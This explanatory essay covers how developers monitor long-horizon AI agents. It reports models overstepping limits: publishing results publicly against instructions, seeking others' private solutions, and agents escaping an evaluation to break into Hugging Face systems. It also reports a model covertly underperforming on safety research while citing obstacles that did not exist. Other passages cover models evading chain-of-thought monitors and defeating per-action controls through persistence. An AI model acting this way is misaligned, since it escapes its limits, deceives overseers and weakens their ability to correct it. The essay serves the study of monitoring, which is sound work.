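OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that worked for much longer than earlier ones and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some employees access to it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one incident it published results on a public site after being told to share them only inside the company. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. OpenAI's existing release tests hadn't captured this behaviour, and the company paused access.

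Many safety controls for AI assistants judge each action separately. A persistent model can defeat such a control even if the control's accuracy on each action stays the same. Suppose the control stops 99.9% of forbidden attempts. A model that gives up after one attempt succeeds in one session in 1,000, while a model that makes 1,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once in 63% of sessions. A model that learns from its failures would succeed more often. Making the control stricter leads to more false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, 63% of harmless sessions with 1,000 actions will set off at least one false alarm.

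Looking at actions together lets a monitor combine weak evidence. Suppose one session in 10,000 is heading towards something the user would forbid, and each action is 1.5 times as likely in such a session as in an ordinary one. Seeing one of these actions raises the chance that the session is heading that way only to about 1.5 in 10,000. After 20 of them the chance is 25%, and after 25 it is 72%. The calculation assumes that each action provides independent evidence, which real actions often don't.

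Sometimes a single action contains no evidence of wrongdoing. An employee may be allowed to read a confidential file and also to edit a public web page. To find out whether the employee leaked anything, someone has to compare the file with what later appears on the page. A monitor that sees one action at a time can't make that comparison, even if the developer has just retrained it.

### Monitoring the whole session

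OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards before restoring limited access. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions, where it had been worse at this than in short ones. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to check. Users also got better tools for inspecting the model's actions.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the replays weren't an exact comparison. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. This is encouraging, but the period was short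 and use was limited.

The replays also tested only known kinds of failure. Commenting on the account, Mowshowitz warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Baldo and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. A policy trained against a reward model that had been corrected for known exploits mostly found different ones. But OpenAI's new monitor looks for any sequence that bypasses a user's constraint or a safety boundary, which makes it more general than a list of past incidents.

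Monitoring whole sessions helps only when the monitor is on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI later acknowledged that its misalignment monitors weren't active in the evaluations where the incident began. Retraining the monitors could not have fixed this gap in coverage.

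OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a much larger system. Activation probes screen much of the traffic, and a language model reviews what they flag. Further agents investigate suspicious cases before alerting a person. The probes may miss unfamiliar problems, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. If the probes missed a behaviour, this sample would have a 50% chance of including at least one example after 14 occurrences and a 95% chance after 59, but the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

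OpenAI has also changed when it reviews agents' work. In March, its monitor for internal coding agents examined sessions only after they had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). That delay matters little for a ten-minute task, but on a three-day task a warning could come three days late. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the monitor now checks the most sensitive traffic at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards gaps of no more than 30 minutes between checks. Slow checking was part of the problem in this case, but the monitor itself may not have been out of date.

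When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real breach. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of this result. OpenAI had also expanded the system after studying the incident, so the replay was a fairly easy test. A real escape during a training run in September is better evidence. By OpenAI's account, the monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

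### When a model writes down less of its reasoning

These monitors read a model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer. That text can show whether the model failed a task by mistake or on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI said its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor. Six months later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model, Astra, was substantially harder to monitor in this way than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

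OpenAI used a set of tests from 2025 in which a second model, the monitor, answers questions about what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitor saw the first model's chain of thought, its actions or both. Astra was harder to monitor when the monitor saw both, and for most lengths of reasoning when it saw only the chain of thought. Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone, but some of that gain was misleading. In one test, it scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation.

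Several changes contributed to the decline, and a developer would have to deal with them differently.

Astra's chains of thought were often shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. This explained most of the decline, and in several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. Refitting the monitor can't restore text the model never wrote. If 30% of chains are empty and the monitor catches 80% of problems in the rest, it catches 56% overall, and even a perfect monitor couldn't catch more than 70%.

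In two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote more. Outside information influenced its answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. A new monitor would have the same difficulty, because the text it reads gives the wrong cause for the answers.

Astra also described some workarounds as ordinary code organisation, while Sol described them as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI attributes most of the gap in this test to the monitor's boundary between suspicious and acceptable text. This looks more like the drift in earlier sections, and new examples or a new threshold might well fix it.

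Astra was also much better at controlling its chain of thought when instructed to, for example by writing only in lowercase. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. These harmless style tests weaken the assumption that Astra couldn't hide its reasoning, though they don't show that it does so in ordinary use. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to, but in one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

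The decline makes OpenAI's other safety figures harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better behaviour, but the same counts would appear with no improvement if the monitor had caught 80% of such actions by Sol and only 37% by Astra. A fall that large seems unlikely for serious actions, which are often visible without the chain of thought. Still, a developer can't compare flag counts between versions without also measuring how detection has changed.

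### What outsiders said about Astra

Two outside organisations tested Astra before release, and OpenAI included their findings in the system card. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold, which supports OpenAI's account of why there is less chain of thought to read. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

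Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers outside OpenAI thought Astra reasoned less in visible text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. Fortune (2026) reported concern about Astra's use of looped transformers, a change to the model's architecture. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

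OpenAI said in September that it was quite confident the architecture hadn't caused Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Its later paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. These findings are compatible with the September statement because reasoning without a chain of thought and controlling one are different abilities. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that its models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more capable.

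### Underperformance that the monitors didn't flag

In September, OpenAI stressed that its worrying results came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. By November it had found a problem in ordinary work. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's report that when researchers gave Astra safety tasks, it had been abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. Astra's chain of thought usually contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the researchers noticed the behaviour themselves after the monitors didn't flag it as misalignment.

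They then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and 16% on those described as capabilities work. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic, and suggested that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly.

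Even a monitor that reads a whole session could easily miss this, because failing a hard task is normal and the difference appears only in averages. If the criteria were independent tests, an auditor would need about 490 of them under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large at the 5% significance level. Criteria from the same task aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. An auditor would also have to suspect that the description mattered, so this is another failure of coverage.

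The next version didn't reverse the trend. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now measures monitorability during training as well as before release, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Measuring it during training could reveal a decline early enough to change the training.

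Those measurements can become outdated too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such a test can help a developer choose between two models even when it gives the wrong rate of misbehaviour for both.
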